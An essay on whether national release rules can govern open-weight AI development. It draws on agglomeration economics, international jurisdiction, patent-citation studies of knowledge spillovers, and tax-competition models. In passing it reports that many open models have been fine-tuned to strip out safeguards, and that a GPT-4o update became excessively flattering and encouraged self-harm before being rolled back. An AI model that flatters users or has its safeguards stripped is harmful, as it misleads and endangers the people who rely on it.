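# Can National Governments Govern Open-Weight AI Development? Talent Clusters, Knowledge Spillovers and Distributed Contributors

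## Open-weight models, knowledge spillovers and the reach of national law

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access only through its own service. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, though OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller ones. Some governments now want to influence whether developers release weights. Here, "release rule" means a legal condition on publishing or exporting weights.

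A government can order a developer not to publish a model, or to publish it only on certain conditions. China already does something similar. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced in October that the two developers had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Such an order is easy to write, but whether it changes what people can download depends on factors no government controls alone: where the people who can build these models live, whether they would rather move than comply, who else is about to publish an equally good model, and what others do with the files after publication.

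### The life of an open model

A model's weights are a long list of numbers stored in files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. An open model goes through five stages (training, first release, modification, hosting and use). The cost of taking part varies enormously from stage to stage.

Most of the money goes into training. A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch and that others can then build on. The developer starts with random numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusts them as the model processes trillions of words of text. Engineers measure the scale of training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A good laptop performing ten trillion operations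 a second would take roughly 19,000 years. Developers finish in weeks or months by using thousands of specialised chips, and they need staff who know how to keep such a run from going wrong.

Releasing a model's weights for the first time, by contrast, means uploading files, which takes a few hours and costs almost nothing. Until then, one company holds the files and can still decide not to release them.

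Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model to make a derivative. They might train the original further on new examples (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, or compress it by storing each number less precisely. A laptop or one rented graphics card is enough for a small model. Modifying a large one costs more, but still far less than the original training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

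Hosting a model means storing its files and serving them to whoever asks. Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main public library of models, needs substantial infrastructure to do this at its scale. Users were downloading OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from the site over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. But anyone with a large enough disk can pass on a copy.

Being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it, and confusing the two makes use the stage people most often get wrong. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. One with a trillion parameters at a byte each takes up a terabyte, about thirty times the memory of a well-equipped laptop. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars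 of hardware to run at full capacity. People who can't afford this hardware can still rent it, or pay a company that has it.

Training and running the largest models require heavy capital, while everything in between is cheap. This difference will matter more to a regulator than any particular price. A regulator can easily find data centres, electricity contracts and payrolls, which belong to companies with lawyers and known addresses, but will find it hard to locate a person merging two models at home.

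### Why firms cluster, and why the reason matters

Firms in the same industry tend to locate near one another, a pattern economists call agglomeration. A firm that profits from its neighbours would lose that extra value, known as its agglomeration rent, by moving away. A government can therefore in principle impose a burden, such as release rules, up to roughly the size of that rent before the firm leaves.

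The classic account of why firms cluster comes from the economist Alfred Marshall. Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr (2010), in *What Causes Industry Agglomeration?*, restate his three causes as savings on moving goods, people and ideas. Firms settle near suppliers and customers to save on shipping. They settle where many workers have the right skills, because a growing firm can hire quickly there and a worker whose employer fails can find another job without moving house. They also settle near one another to learn, in places where, as Marshall put it, "the mysteries of the trade become no mystery". Economists now call this learning a localised knowledge spillover, because people nearby gain from what someone knows without paying its full value.

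Knowledge spillovers often involve tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people pick up by working beside those who have it. Codified knowledge has already been put into papers, code or weights, and can be shared like any other file. If building a leading model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, then publishing its weights gives the world that model but not the ability to build the next one.

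AI companies cluster around places like San Francisco and Beijing, but that alone doesn't show that knowledge spillovers are strong. All of Marshall's causes would produce the same clustering, and so would natural advantages that make some places suit an industry. Shipbuilders and oil refiners, for example, might both locate on the coast without learning anything from each other. Earlier work by Ellison and Glaeser estimated that natural advantages explain about 20 percent of the clustering in US manufacturing, and they thought the true figure was probably higher.

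To pull the causes apart, Ellison and colleagues looked at which *different* industries locate together. Within a single industry, plants resemble one another in every way at once. Across industries they don't: some pairs trade goods but hire quite different workers, and others hire the same workers but never trade. The economists took 122 US manufacturing industries, which gives 7,381 pairs, and scored each pair with an index:

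γ = Σ (sᵢ − x)(sⱼ − x) / (1 − Σ x²)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the shares of each industry's jobs in a given area, x is that area's average share across all manufacturing, and the sums run over all areas. The index is positive when the same places have more than their share of both industries. They then tested how well trade links, similar workforces and shared technology predicted the index, holding natural advantages constant.

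All three of Marshall's causes mattered. With every variable on the same scale, a one-unit rise in trade links was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in the index, compared with 0.12 for similar workforces and 0.10 for shared technology, though these differences were not statistically significant. The figure for natural advantages was 0.16, larger than for any one of Marshall's causes but smaller than for the three combined. Spillovers were the hardest to measure. The study inferred them from research spending and patent citations, which are imperfect proxies, and when engineers change jobs and take ideas with them, the effect may be counted under similar workforces instead.

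These numbers come from factories in the 1980s and 1990s and don't carry over to AI, but the lesson that a cluster's cause affects how easily its members can be drawn away does. If AI developers stay for the skilled workers, a country that lures away a few hundred of the right people could weaken the cluster. If they stay for suppliers, their location depends on access to chips, power and investors. If they stay to pick up ideas from nearby companies, a company that leaves loses that benefit even if it takes all its staff along. If they came for cheap electricity or a subsidy, another government can offer the same.

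### What a state may command

A ministry also needs legal authority over the people it gives orders to, which international lawyers call jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the usual division of jurisdiction into the power to make law that applies to someone, the power to apply it through courts and tribunals, and the power to compel compliance. This division matters greatly for AI models because a state's power to make law extends much further than its power to enforce it.

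Three grounds for making law matter most for model releases, and a 2006 report of the United Nations International Law Commission explains each of them. Territory is the plainest: a state may regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders, and it may also claim authority over conduct abroad if some essential part of that conduct took place at home. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Under the effects doctrine it may regulate foreigners acting abroad if what they do has a substantial effect inside its territory. (States also claim authority over foreign acts that threaten their security, which a government worried about cyberattacks might well invoke.)

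The European Union regulates foreign developers through its market. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A developer in Hangzhou or California that offers its model to Europeans must, in principle, follow European rules.

How far this can stretch is disputed. Ryngaert describes a general requirement for a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and says some links may be too weak, such as a foreign payment that passes through an American bank only because it is in dollars. Competition law offers a precedent for the broad view. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurers that British law already covered. Nobody has settled whether a resident's ability to download a file from a foreign server is a sufficient connection.

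A state's power to enforce its law is much narrower than its power to apply that law to conduct abroad. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, Turkey had tried a French national over a deadly collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but may apply its law at home to events abroad. Turkey could hold the trial because the French ship had come to Istanbul. Similarly, a ministry can fine a foreign developer's local subsidiary, seize its local assets, or order local hosts to take the files down, but it can't send officers to a data centre in another country. If the developer has no staff, money or customers in the ministry's country, the law still applies but the ministry has no practical way to enforce it against the developer.

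### Four tests for a release rule

For a national release rule to achieve what the ministry wants, four things have to be true:

1. The developers are within the state's reach.
2. They don't leave.
3. No one elsewhere soon supplies an equal model.
4. Nobody can undo the result after release.

The reach of national law depends on a government's ability to enforce rules as well as make them. A government can enforce its rules against a company whose researchers and bank accounts are in the country, but mostly can't against a foreign company that has a popular model and no local office.

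A developer will stay in a country if the regulatory burden it could escape by moving is smaller than its agglomeration rent plus the cost of the move. Moving its headquarters would not free it from a rule that covers everyone who sells into a large market, because it would still have to comply or give up those customers. A rule that covers only companies based in the country gives them a reason to leave.

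If a government blocks a model's release, another source will eventually publish an equally capable one. The time this takes is the replacement delay. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. That lag isn't quite the same as the replacement delay, and the estimates are old for this field, but they suggest that a ministry should plan for a delay of months rather than decades.

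The last condition matters most when a ministry allows a release on terms. Suppose it requires the developer to train the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer of a closed model can meet this requirement and fix later failures. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also delete any external filter that comes with an open model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so tamper-resistant training can at most make this harder. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) concedes part of the point in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48) by leaving out technology that is already public. An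 outright ban on release avoids the problem unless somebody leaks the weights.

Needing all four is a demanding standard, but the consequences of falling short depend on which one is missing. A rule that can't reach the developers achieves nothing. If the only problem is that a rival publishes an equal model after nine months, the rule has still created a nine-month delay, and its value depends on how people use that time.

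A rule could also pass every test and still be a bad idea. Webster thinks that Beijing "certainly has the ability" to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials had not seen the open models released by August 2026 as an unacceptable risk. He lists what China gets from them, including users around the world, goodwill, possible cloud business, and attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff. If he's right, we can learn about Beijing's preferences from the steady flow of Chinese releases, but very little about its power. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) describes whether a release is worth its risks as partly a value judgment. People who disagree completely about that can still agree on whether an order would work, which is a factual question.

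### The case for a hold and the case against

Those who think national rules can work point to the small number of developers. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a relatively small number of companies had made most of the release decisions for highly capable models. Few organisations can assemble the chips, power and experienced people that training still requires, and those that can are easy to identify and hard to relocate. If their know-how is largely tacit and local, they can't simply transfer it to a country with looser rules. On this view, a ministry only has to deal with a handful of companies before they release a model, rather than police millions of users.

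The opposing view focuses on what happens after a model is released. Casper and colleagues write that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, "often across jurisdictions", and that nobody can monitor them centrally. Contributors in dozens of countries improve one another's work, and no single government has authority over more than a fraction of them. These contributors may not always need a large developer's help, because they can use distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) or decentralised training (pooling many independent participants' computers over the internet). If a country stops its own developers from releasing models, its citizens may download models from elsewhere.

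Much of this disagreement comes from talking about different stages of development, since a few companies can train nearly all the base models that matter while thousands of people make derivatives. The remaining dispute is over how far contributors can get before they need a new base model, and whether developers in other countries will keep giving them one. If every government with a capable developer enforced the same rule, contributors would have to train a competitive base model themselves. If even one government held out, the rule would only delay contributors until that country's developers caught up.

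## How local knowledge spillovers are and how that is measured

A strong domestic cluster gives a government little leverage if engineers on another continent pick up its know-how as fast as engineers nearby.

It is hard to test how local knowledge spillovers are because nobody can watch an idea move. In 1991, the economist Paul Krugman thought economists should focus on the other causes of clustering, partly because knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, replied that some of these flows do leave one. A US patent lists its inventors' home towns and the earlier patents that it, in principle, builds on, so a researcher can trace an invention from where it originated to where others later used it. Economists have been refining or criticizing this method ever since.

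### Citations and controls

Jaffe and colleagues began with 798 patents that American universities had applied for in 1975 and 1980, and added corporate patents from the same years and technologies. They assigned each patent to the country, state and metropolitan area where the largest number of its inventors lived. They then found every patent that had cited one of these originals by the end of 1989, about 10,000 in all. Their main comparison excludes citations from the organisation that owned the original, because an organisation building on its own work isn't a spillover.

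Citations to a patent can cluster near where it originated because people nearby learn from it, or because many people in the same field already live there. For example, many of Stanford's patents concern semiconductors, and many people who work on semiconductors live in Silicon Valley, so many citations would come from there even if living near Stanford taught nobody anything. To account for this, Jaffe and colleagues matched each citing patent with a control patent that had the same technology class and application year and the closest possible grant date, but didn't cite the original. The controls show how often a patent in that field would share the original's location anyway. If the citing patents share it more often, the excess is evidence of a local spillover.

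To check that the excess was more than luck, they calculated

t = (p₁ − p₀) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n}

Here p₁ is the share of citing patents from the same place as the original, p₀ is the same share for the controls, and n is the number of citations. The denominator is the typical gap between p₁ and p₀ that arises by chance. If there were no real difference, t would exceed 1.645 only about one time in twenty.

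Take the 2,046 citations to university patents from 1980. Of the citing patents, 69.3 percent came from the United States, against 58.5 percent of the controls. The gap is 0.108, and the bottom of the fraction is √[(0.693 × 0.307 + 0.585 × 0.415) / 2,046], or 0.0149, so t is 7.24. The same sum for smaller areas gives even larger values:

| Same area as the original | Citing patents | Controls | Gap in points | Ratio | t |
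|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 69.3% | 58.5% | 10.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| State | 10.5% | 4.1% | 6.4 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Metropolitan area | 6.9% | 1.1% | 5.8 | 6.3 | 9.6 |

The city effect is far larger than the country effect when measured as a ratio, but in percentage points the country gap is the largest of the three, because many more patents share a country than share a city. Even so, 93 percent of these citations came from outside the original patent's metropolitan area, and 31 percent came from abroad. When economists call spillovers localised, they mean more local than chance would predict. A ministry that hopes to deny know-how to foreign rivals needs spillovers to be far more local than that, since one capable foreign developer is enough to supply the missing model.

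The 1975 patents gave weaker results. Patents from large corporations showed no country effect (62.9 percent of citing patents were American, against 63.1 percent of controls). The 1975 data also suggested that local effects fade as an invention ages. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that the chance of a citation to a university patent coming from the same state fell from 9.7 percent in the first year to 5.3 percent after ten years, while the chance of it coming from the same country fell only from 67.1 to 64.6 percent. They couldn't reproduce the fading with the 1980 patents, perhaps because those patents were too recent.

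Patent examiners add some citations, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent cited in their own. Jaffe and colleagues argued that these citations could only make a local pattern harder to detect, because they saw no reason for citations to patents the inventor hadn't learned from to be especially local. Later critics disputed that assumption.

### Narrower technology classes

A control is only as good as the classification used to choose it. Jaffe and colleagues used about 400 broad classes, one of which was "Robots". If an engineer in Silicon Valley patents a robot arm for handling silicon wafers and another engineer there cites it, the control might be a milking robot from Wisconsin. Only the citing patent is local, but that may be entirely because people who build wafer-handling robots live near chip companies.

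Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, raised this objection and redid the test with much narrower subclasses, of which the patent system had about 100,000. In their strictest version, the control patent also had to share a subclass with the original patent. The state and metropolitan effects disappeared, but the country effect remained.

For a national regulator, that is the right one to survive. San Francisco and Boston are under the same federal law, so Washington has little reason to care whether knowledge moves more easily within either city than between them. It has every reason to care whether knowledge moves more easily from San Francisco to Boston than to Beijing. (The city effect bears on agglomeration rent instead.)

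*Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, the reply by Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), disputed some of the critics' key assumptions and their reading of the numbers. According to *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Murata, Nakajima and colleagues, 2013), Henderson and colleagues saw no systematic evidence that narrower subclasses produce closer technological matches. Narrow classes also leave most citing patents without a control. For citations to patents from the late 1970s, Murata and colleagues found a control in the same broad class for 60.2 percent of citing patents, but for only 18.7 percent under the narrow rule. *Geographic Constraints on Knowledge Spillovers* (Singh and Marx, 2012) calls this a dilemma because broad classes may miss real technological relationships, while narrow ones leave a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

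Thompson and Fox-Kean's main result rested on 2,122 controls, so the city effect might have been there but too small for them to see. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, checked this with far more data. They took 44,016 patents that the US office granted to companies and institutions in 1976, each with at least one inventor in the United States, and collected ten years of citations to them. They did the same for 1986, 1996 and, with a slightly shorter window, 2006. With the strictest controls, the share of citing patents from the same place as the original compares with the share of controls as follows:

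| Originals from | Same country | Same state | Same metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 66.4% v 61.3% | 9.6% v 8.7% (not significant) | 8.1% v 7.3% (not significant) |
| 1986 | 71.2% v 58.5% | 10.7% v 7.6% | 8.7% v 5.9% |
| 1996 | 77.0% v 58.1% | 15.0% v 10.7% | 11.9% v 8.1% |
| 2006 | 78.0% v 58.1% | 18.3% v 12.5% | 14.1% v 9.4% |

Thompson and Fox-Kean were right about the 1970s. Even with 34,059 controls, the state and metropolitan gaps for 1976 are under one point and could easily be due to chance. From 1986 onwards, every gap is statistically significant and keeps growing. The country gap rose from 5 points to 20 during the decades when the internet was expected to make distance irrelevant.

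The growth was uneven. Among citations to Californian patents from 2006, 36.5 percent came from California, against 23.1 percent of controls. For New York the figures were 6.4 and 7.5 percent, which shows no local effect. The strict comparison also has a weakness, because Kwon and colleagues found strict controls for fewer than half of the citing patents in each group but compared those controls with all the citing patents that had a broad match. If inventors in thinly populated subclasses are unusually scattered or unusually close together, that accounts for some of the gap between citing patents and controls.

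### Distances and laboratories

State and city boundaries are a crude way to measure nearness. A test based only on whether two inventors share a state treats New Haven and Los Angeles as equally far from Boston. Murata and colleagues instead used the distances between inventors' home towns. They analyzed 115,905 patents from 1975 to 1979 and the 647,983 later patents that cited them, leaving out citations by the same owner or inventor, and treated each technology class separately.

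For each patent class, Murata, Nakajima and colleagues plotted how far the citing inventors lived from the inventors of the cited patents. They then simulated 1,000 sets of citations by drawing at random from the citing patents and their controls, and plotted those distances. They counted a class as local if its real citations bunched up at some distance more than nearly all the simulated ones did. With broad controls, more than 70 percent of 384 classes were local. With narrow controls, about a third of 360 were local and more than a tenth were *dispersed*, meaning the citing inventors lived farther away than chance would predict. In an earlier version of the paper (2011), they give butchering as an example of a local class and toys as a dispersed one.

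This explains part of Thompson and Fox-Kean's result. If a researcher pools butchering with toys, the two patterns cancel and no local effect remains. State and metropolitan boundaries also hide some local effects. With narrow controls, tests based on those boundaries missed more than 60 percent of the classes that the distance test identified as local. In most of the local classes, citations clustered somewhere within 200 kilometres. Murata and colleagues also calculated how bad the controls would have to be to explain the results away, and concluded that most classes remain local unless the hidden bias is extremely large. Still, two thirds of the classes showed no local pattern under narrow controls, so an assumption that any given technology spreads locally would probably be wrong.

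Buzard, Carlino and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Knowledge Spillovers*, studied patent citations in clusters where research laboratories are closer together than local manufacturing employment would predict. They used the locations of 1,035 laboratories between Virginia and New Hampshire and 645 in California. Inventors in the north-eastern clusters identified at a scale of 5 miles obtained 8,526 patents in 1996 and 1997, which later received 76,669 citations. Of the citing patents, 3.68 percent came from the same cluster as the original, compared with 0.93 percent of the control patents, a ratio of 3.9. At a scale of 10 miles the ratio fell to 2.6. In California it was about 2 at both scales. The results held when control patents also had to share a narrow subclass with the original and the citing patent.

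Despite the high ratios, few citations are local. Even in the tightest north-eastern clusters, more than 96 percent of outside citations came from elsewhere.

### What a national border adds

If inventors learn mostly from people within a few miles, they will also learn mostly from people in their own country, even if the border itself has no effect. To separate the effect of borders from that of proximity, Singh and Marx analyzed about 4 million citations to 631,586 American corporate patents from 1975 to 2004. They estimated how the chance that one patent cites another depends jointly on whether the inventors share a country, a state and a metropolitan area, how many miles apart they live, and how closely related their technologies are.

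Singh and Marx found that borders mattered even after they allowed for distance. The same-country effect was several times as strong as the same-state effect, and it grew over the thirty years while the state effect shrank. To explain the effect of national borders, they point to differences in language, culture, institutions and economic conditions. The effect of state borders is more surprising, because people on both sides share a language, a currency and most of their law. Even so, MIT News reported in *Study details the quirky geography of knowledge sharing* that inventors within 20 miles of a state line were considerably more likely to have their patents cited on their own side of it.

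An earlier study by Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen, which Kwon and colleagues mention, seems to point the other way. It measured how long inventors took to cite a patent and found that foreigners' delay relative to domestic inventors shrank between 1975 and 1999. Both findings can be true, because foreigners may make up a smaller share of those who cite American patents than their share of patenting would suggest, and still get the knowledge sooner than they used to. Speed matters more for a release rule because it affects the replacement delay.

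Part of the country effect may also reflect national differences in how many references applicants list. If American applicants list more than foreign ones, citations to any American patent will come disproportionately from the United States, whether or not knowledge stays there. A control matched on technology and date doesn't remove that difference. Singh and Marx compared the citations inventors add with those examiners add, which made borders look even more important. But that check doesn't rule this explanation out, because a national habit of citing more would show up in the citations inventors add.

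### Citations that run backwards

All these studies treat a citation as a sign that one inventor learned from another. *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers* (Arora, Belenzon and Lee, 2017) tests that assumption using patents that cite later inventions. In one example, a patent with an official invention date of 31 December 2008 cites an invention dated 24 February 2009. This can happen because an application often inherits its date from an earlier filing, and the applicant or examiner adds a reference without noticing that the cited invention came later. In these cases, the citing inventor can't have learned from the cited invention.

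Arora and colleagues call such cases, about 4 percent of their sample, priority reversals. Another 25 percent are disclosure reversals, in which the cited invention existed but was still unpublished when the citing inventor filed. The citing inventor could have learned of it only through private contact.

Their reasoning runs as follows. Let π be the chance that a later invention builds on an earlier one and θ the chance that the two are merely related, and let α and β be the chances that building or relatedness leads to a citation. The extra citations that an ordinary patent gets from nearby inventors, compared with distant ones, are then

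α(π_near − π_far) + β(θ_near − θ_far)

The first term drops out for a reversed citation, because nobody could have built on the cited invention. If neighbours learn more from one another's inventions, ordinary citations should be more local than reversed ones.

Among more than 2 million citations from patents published between 2001 and 2014, reversed citations were more local than ordinary ones. The average distance between inventors was 826 miles for reversed citations and 956 miles for ordinary ones, and 39 percent of reversed citations linked inventors within 50 miles of each other, compared with 26 percent of ordinary ones. Some of this difference comes from companies citing their own unpublished work, which accounts for a third of the reversals. Arora and colleagues therefore removed those citations and compared pairs of patents with matched controls. A distance of up to 50 miles between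 inventors lowered the probability of a citation by 9.4 percent for ordinary citations and 11.6 percent for reversed ones. For priority reversals, where private contact is the least plausible explanation, the figure was 8.9 percent, almost the same as for ordinary citations. Removing patents that shared an attorney made no real difference.

This does serious damage to the city-level evidence. Jaffe and colleagues had assumed that citations nobody learned from would not be especially local, and here they are just as local as the rest. The gap between citing patents and controls, which Murata and Buzard and their colleagues also rely on, can no longer serve as a measure of how much neighbours learn from each other's inventions. Some of it, perhaps nearly all of it, reflects the fact that people in the same place work on similar problems, more similar than even narrow patent classes reveal.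 Buzard and colleagues' own numbers point the same way. In their north-eastern 5-mile clusters, the citations that examiners had added were still 2.4 times as likely as controls to be local, although an examiner's reference is poor evidence that the inventor knew of the earlier work. (For citations that inventors had added, the ratio was 4.0.)

Arora and colleagues accept that inventors might still draw on a pool of background knowledge that circulates locally. Two engineers who hear the same thing from a former colleague can produce related inventions in either order, and an examiner can connect them in either direction. This knowledge is closer to what AI developers would call know-how than to anything in a patent claim. But backward citations don't show that such a pool exists, because specialisation alone would also produce them.

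Arora and colleagues studied only inventors in the contiguous United States, so they did not test the country effect. The national figures could have the same flaw, because countries specialise just as cities do.

### Job changes, joint work and distant partners

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) studied semiconductor patents and the careers of the engineers who held them. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and that engineers who moved between firms in a region helped to spread it there. An engineer who changes employers remembers which approaches failed, so the new company can benefit from that knowledge without anyone there reading a patent.

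Breschi and Lissoni (2009), in *Mobility of Skilled Workers and Co-invention Networks*, traced which inventors had worked together. Much of the apparent effect of living nearby on knowledge spillovers disappeared once they accounted for inventors who changed firms and for ties between co-inventors. They argue that distance matters largely because people who change jobs tend to stay in the same city, so their contacts stay local too.

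Nobody could control knowledge that spread freely through a city, but knowledge that travels with particular people stays in a country while they do. A government would therefore be trying to keep the people, and AI researchers do move between countries. This movement also blurs the idea of a spillover, since a company that hires a rival's engineer on a large salary is paying for at least some of what she knows.

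Conversation also contributes to knowledge spillovers, over very short distances. Arzaghi and Henderson's study of Manhattan advertising agencies, cited by Buzard and colleagues, found that the benefits of having other agencies nearby were large but disappeared after about half a mile. This finding may not apply to engineering, and an agency's neighbours may bring it business as well as ideas.

Firms in one cluster also learn from firms in others. Bathelt, Malmberg and Maskell (2004), in *Clusters and Knowledge*, distinguish "local buzz", the news and gossip that people pick up by being in a place, from "global pipelines", the links that firms deliberately build with distant partners. A pipeline takes effort and trust to set up, but what one firm learns through it can reach its neighbours through local buzz.

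An odd result in Jaffe and colleagues' data would fit this picture. When a patent's owner had built heavily on it, citations by outsiders were more likely than usual to come from the same state or city. They had expected this, because suppliers, customers and other partners would be the outsiders best placed to learn from such a patent. But among the 1975 patents, these outside citations were also more likely to come from abroad, which puzzled them. A firm with close partners both nearby and overseas would produce that pattern. This is a problem for a regulator because a pipeline needs only two organisations, so one or two foreign developers could learn most of what mattered even if know-how stayed overwhelmingly at home on average.

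### Patents and AI know-how

Much of what researchers discover is never patented. Jaffe and colleagues noted that US law did not then allow patents on algorithms or computer programs, that firms may prefer secrecy, and that basic research may spread through journals, which reach everyone at once. AI developers publish papers, code and weights that people everywhere can read the same day, but they keep secret much of what it takes to run a large training job. Patent citations capture very little of either kind of knowledge. The published knowledge probably spreads faster than patented inventions do, so citation studies would make it look more local than it is. They could also easily make the unpublished knowledge look more mobile than it is, because much of it is tacit.

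The category closest to AI in Kwon and colleagues' study is computers and communications. Among citations to patents from 2006 in that field, 77.2 percent came from the United States, against 57.9 percent of the strictest controls. The metropolitan gap was smaller (12.8 against 8.0 percent) and only just significant, and the state gap wasn't significant. If AI resembles the rest of computing, its know-how is more clearly concentrated in its home country than in its home city. That is mildly encouraging for national rules, but nearly a quarter of the citations still came from abroad, and patents that originate in the United States are weak evidence of how engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou learn from one another.

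Patent data also appear too slowly to measure a replacement delay of months. The average citation to a 1980 patent came from an application filed more than four years after the cited patent's. The US patent office now usually waits 18 months before it publishes an application, so a delay of months could be over before any relevant application was published.

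## When AI developers accept a national rule instead of moving

Even if know-how stays mostly in one country, a strict release rule could still drive developers abroad. Economists have long worried that when companies can move freely, governments will undercut each other's taxes in a race to the bottom. *Agglomeration, integration and tax harmonization* (Baldwin and Krugman, 2004) shows why a country with a strong cluster may avoid this. Its government can tax part of the agglomeration rent, the extra profit firms earn from being in the cluster, without any firm leaving.

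### How much a cluster can bear

The model has two countries, north and south. Workers stay put, while entrepreneurs go wherever they will be best off after tax, and all of them start in the north. The north sets its tax rate, the south responds, and then the entrepreneurs decide. Let Ω be an entrepreneur's real income before tax in the north, divided by what she would earn if she moved south alone. If the north taxes her at rate t, she is indifferent between the countries when the southern rate t* satisfies

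1 − t* = Ω(1 − t)

Suppose a developer can earn 1.2 times as much before tax in the north, where the cluster is, as in the south (Ω = 1.2), and the north taxes 30 percent. If she stays in the north, she keeps 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, of what she could earn before tax in the south. The south would have to tax her less than 16 percent to attract her, so the cluster lets the north charge 14 percentage points more than the south without losing her.

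Baldwin and Krugman leave out the cost of moving. With that added, and a rule in place of the tax, a firm stays as long as

R + M > C

where R is the agglomeration rent per year, M is the cost of moving spread over the years the firm expects to benefit, and C is the extra yearly cost of the home country's rule compared with the destination's.

The rent also depends on the other firms staying. Ω compares staying with being the only firm to leave. If a large developer leaves and others follow, much of the rent goes with them. Baldwin and Krugman warn that a country that taxes too much may lose its cluster for good. A ministry therefore can't safely look for the limit by making its rule stricter until companies start to leave.

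European tax data fit the model fairly well. From 1965 to 2000, Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries collected more corporate tax relative to GDP than Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. The gap widened until the mid-1980s, even as trade barriers fell. Baldwin and Krugman admit that corporate tax relative to GDP is an imperfect measure of the tax burden companies faced.

In the model, the south can only lure entrepreneurs by cutting a tax that its own workers also pay, and the revenue it would lose discourages it from trying. A country with no release rule, by contrast, loses no revenue by continuing without one. Baldwin and Krugman also found that an agreed minimum tax, set just below the lowest rate in force, would help the north without hurting the south, because it would stop the south from threatening to go lower. A minimum release rule set the same way would change nothing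 if the most permissive country already lets developers publish whatever they like, because that country has no restrictions left to loosen. Governments could instead agree not to subsidise developers who move, but that would probably be harder to police.

### Evidence from taxes and job contracts

*Do Agglomeration Economies Reduce the Sensitivity of Firm Location to Tax Differentials?* (Brülhart, Jametti and Schmidheiny, 2012) tested the theory in Switzerland, where cantons and municipalities set their own corporate taxes. Average rates ranged from 5.5 to 17.6 percent across cantons. With few exceptions, the law stops local governments from offering one industry a lower rate than another, so if clustered industries respond less to the same tax differences, clustering is a likely reason.

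The economists counted 26,233 firms that started up in the 213 largest municipalities between 1999 and 2002, and estimated how the effect of taxes changed with how clustered an industry was. In software, which was among the least clustered fifth of industries, cutting the local tax rate by one percentage point brought a municipality about 0.051 extra firms, compared with an average of 0.925 new firms per industry in each municipality. The same cut brought only 0.023 extra firms in watchmaking, which was in the most clustered fifth. The estimate behind these two figures is statistically weak, significant only at the 10 percent level, though several other versions of the model gave clearer results in the same direction.

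AI developers look more like the watchmakers than like Swiss software firms of the 1990s, which were spread across the country. They may be even harder to move than the study suggests, because it covers new firms, which have no office or staff to relocate. A firm that moves within Switzerland also stays near most of its old suppliers and customers. Brülhart and colleagues cite a British study by Devereux and others, which found that government grants attracted more plants to regions that already had plants in the same industry. A country with strict release rules should therefore worry most about rivals that already have AI clusters.

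Companies also depend on people, who can leave a country without them. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patents to track where inventors lived in eight rich countries between 1977 and 2000. They focused on the top 1 percent of inventors, who averaged 1,019 patent citations over a career, compared with 11 for the median inventor. Since the highest tax rates mostly affect the highest earners, they compared this group with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. This removes the effect of anything else that made a country more or less attractive to both groups.

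They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of inventors in a country when the share of income they keep after tax changes by 1 percent. It was about 0.03 for star inventors working in their home country and about 1 for foreign stars. If a country raises its top tax rate from 40 to 46 percent, top earners keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is 10 percent less. The country would then lose about 0.3 percent of its home-grown stars and 10 percent of its foreign ones. Other comparison groups gave lower elasticities for foreign stars, down to 0.63, but these were still far higher than the figure for home-grown stars.

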